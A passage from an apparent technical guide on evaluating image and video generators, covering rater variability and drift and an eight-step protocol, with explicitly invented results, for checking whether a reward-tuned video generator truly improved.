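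Yu and colleagues had people rate image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction separately. A factual error did not lower the quality rating unless the image also had a visible defect. This let them see that Midjourney V7 had strong aesthetics but got relatively many facts wrong.

Raters' tastes and cultural knowledge vary, so the choice of raters affects the result. If several groups use the generator, the developer can recruit raters from each and report each group's ratings separately.

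Video is slow to evaluate. Du and colleagues' professional annotators spent about 20 seconds on each five-second clip and needed about ten days for 9,788 pairs. At that pace, three people would need a combined 13 hours to each label 800 clips, 400 from each of two versions. This is practical for a release, but too slow for every checkpoint.

People's standards can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, and its two ratings had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. Its ratings out of 10 rose by an average of 0.44 points between rounds, though this increase was not statistically significant.

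Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to the first ratings. Its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared when they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The corrected difference was −0.16 (interval −0.77 to 0.45), so a modest real gain remains possible. For generators, the simplest protection is to show raters clips from both versions in the same session instead of comparing new ratings with old ones. Repeating a few pairs then shows how consistent the raters are.

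### A protocol for a tuned video generator

Suppose a developer has tuned a video generator on a VLM-based reward model and wants to know whether the tuned generator follows prompts better than its predecessor. The results below are invented and continue the example of the judge whose pass rate rose from 70% to 80%.

1. Write down what the tuning should change, and set aside 500 prompts that nobody has used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. Some should demand strong movement, and others should leave people, style and setting open. This prevents a lucky choice of checkpoint from looking like progress, and it separates intended changes from drift.

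2. Generate ten clips per prompt with each version, using the same length, resolution and system prompt, and keep every failed clip. This catches apparent gains that come from different settings or from discarding bad results.

3. Score all 10,000 clips with one version of a held-out judge, and have it re-score 200 older clips that people have already labelled. The judge's pass rate rises from 70% to 80%, while its excess on the older clips stays at 4 points. This step can catch a change in the judge, and here it finds none.

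4. Report movement, steadiness and image quality separately, with the number of clips behind each score. The share of clips that move falls from 68% to 45%. A VBench total could hide that loss behind higher scores for steadiness.

5. Compare the ten clips for each prompt using a diversity metric. For the open prompts, also compare the shares of different people, colours and settings with the predecessor's. This catches a narrower range of output and changes in the defaults, which a judge that sees one clip at a time cannot detect.

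6. Choose 400 prompts at random and have people label one randomly chosen clip per prompt from each version, without knowing which version made it. They watch the whole clip, so they can notice faults that fall between the judge's sampled frames. The corrected pass rates are 66% and 65%. This step can expose a preference shared by the judge and the reward model. To calculate the interval, resample whole prompts, because clips for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

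7. Show people 400 blind pairs and ask separately about prompt following, movement, visual faults and overall preference. Repeat some pairs with the sides swapped to catch careless answers and a habit of choosing one side. People prefer the look of the tuned clips 60% of the time but the predecessor's movement 65% of the time. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, so both differences are clear. The developer can report a better look, but has no evidence of better prompt following and has found a loss of movement.

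8. If the developer then tunes again to restore the movement, repeat the human labelling on the new clips and use prompts that played no part in the repair. This catches a correction that no longer fits the generator, and a repair that works only on the prompts that revealed the problem.
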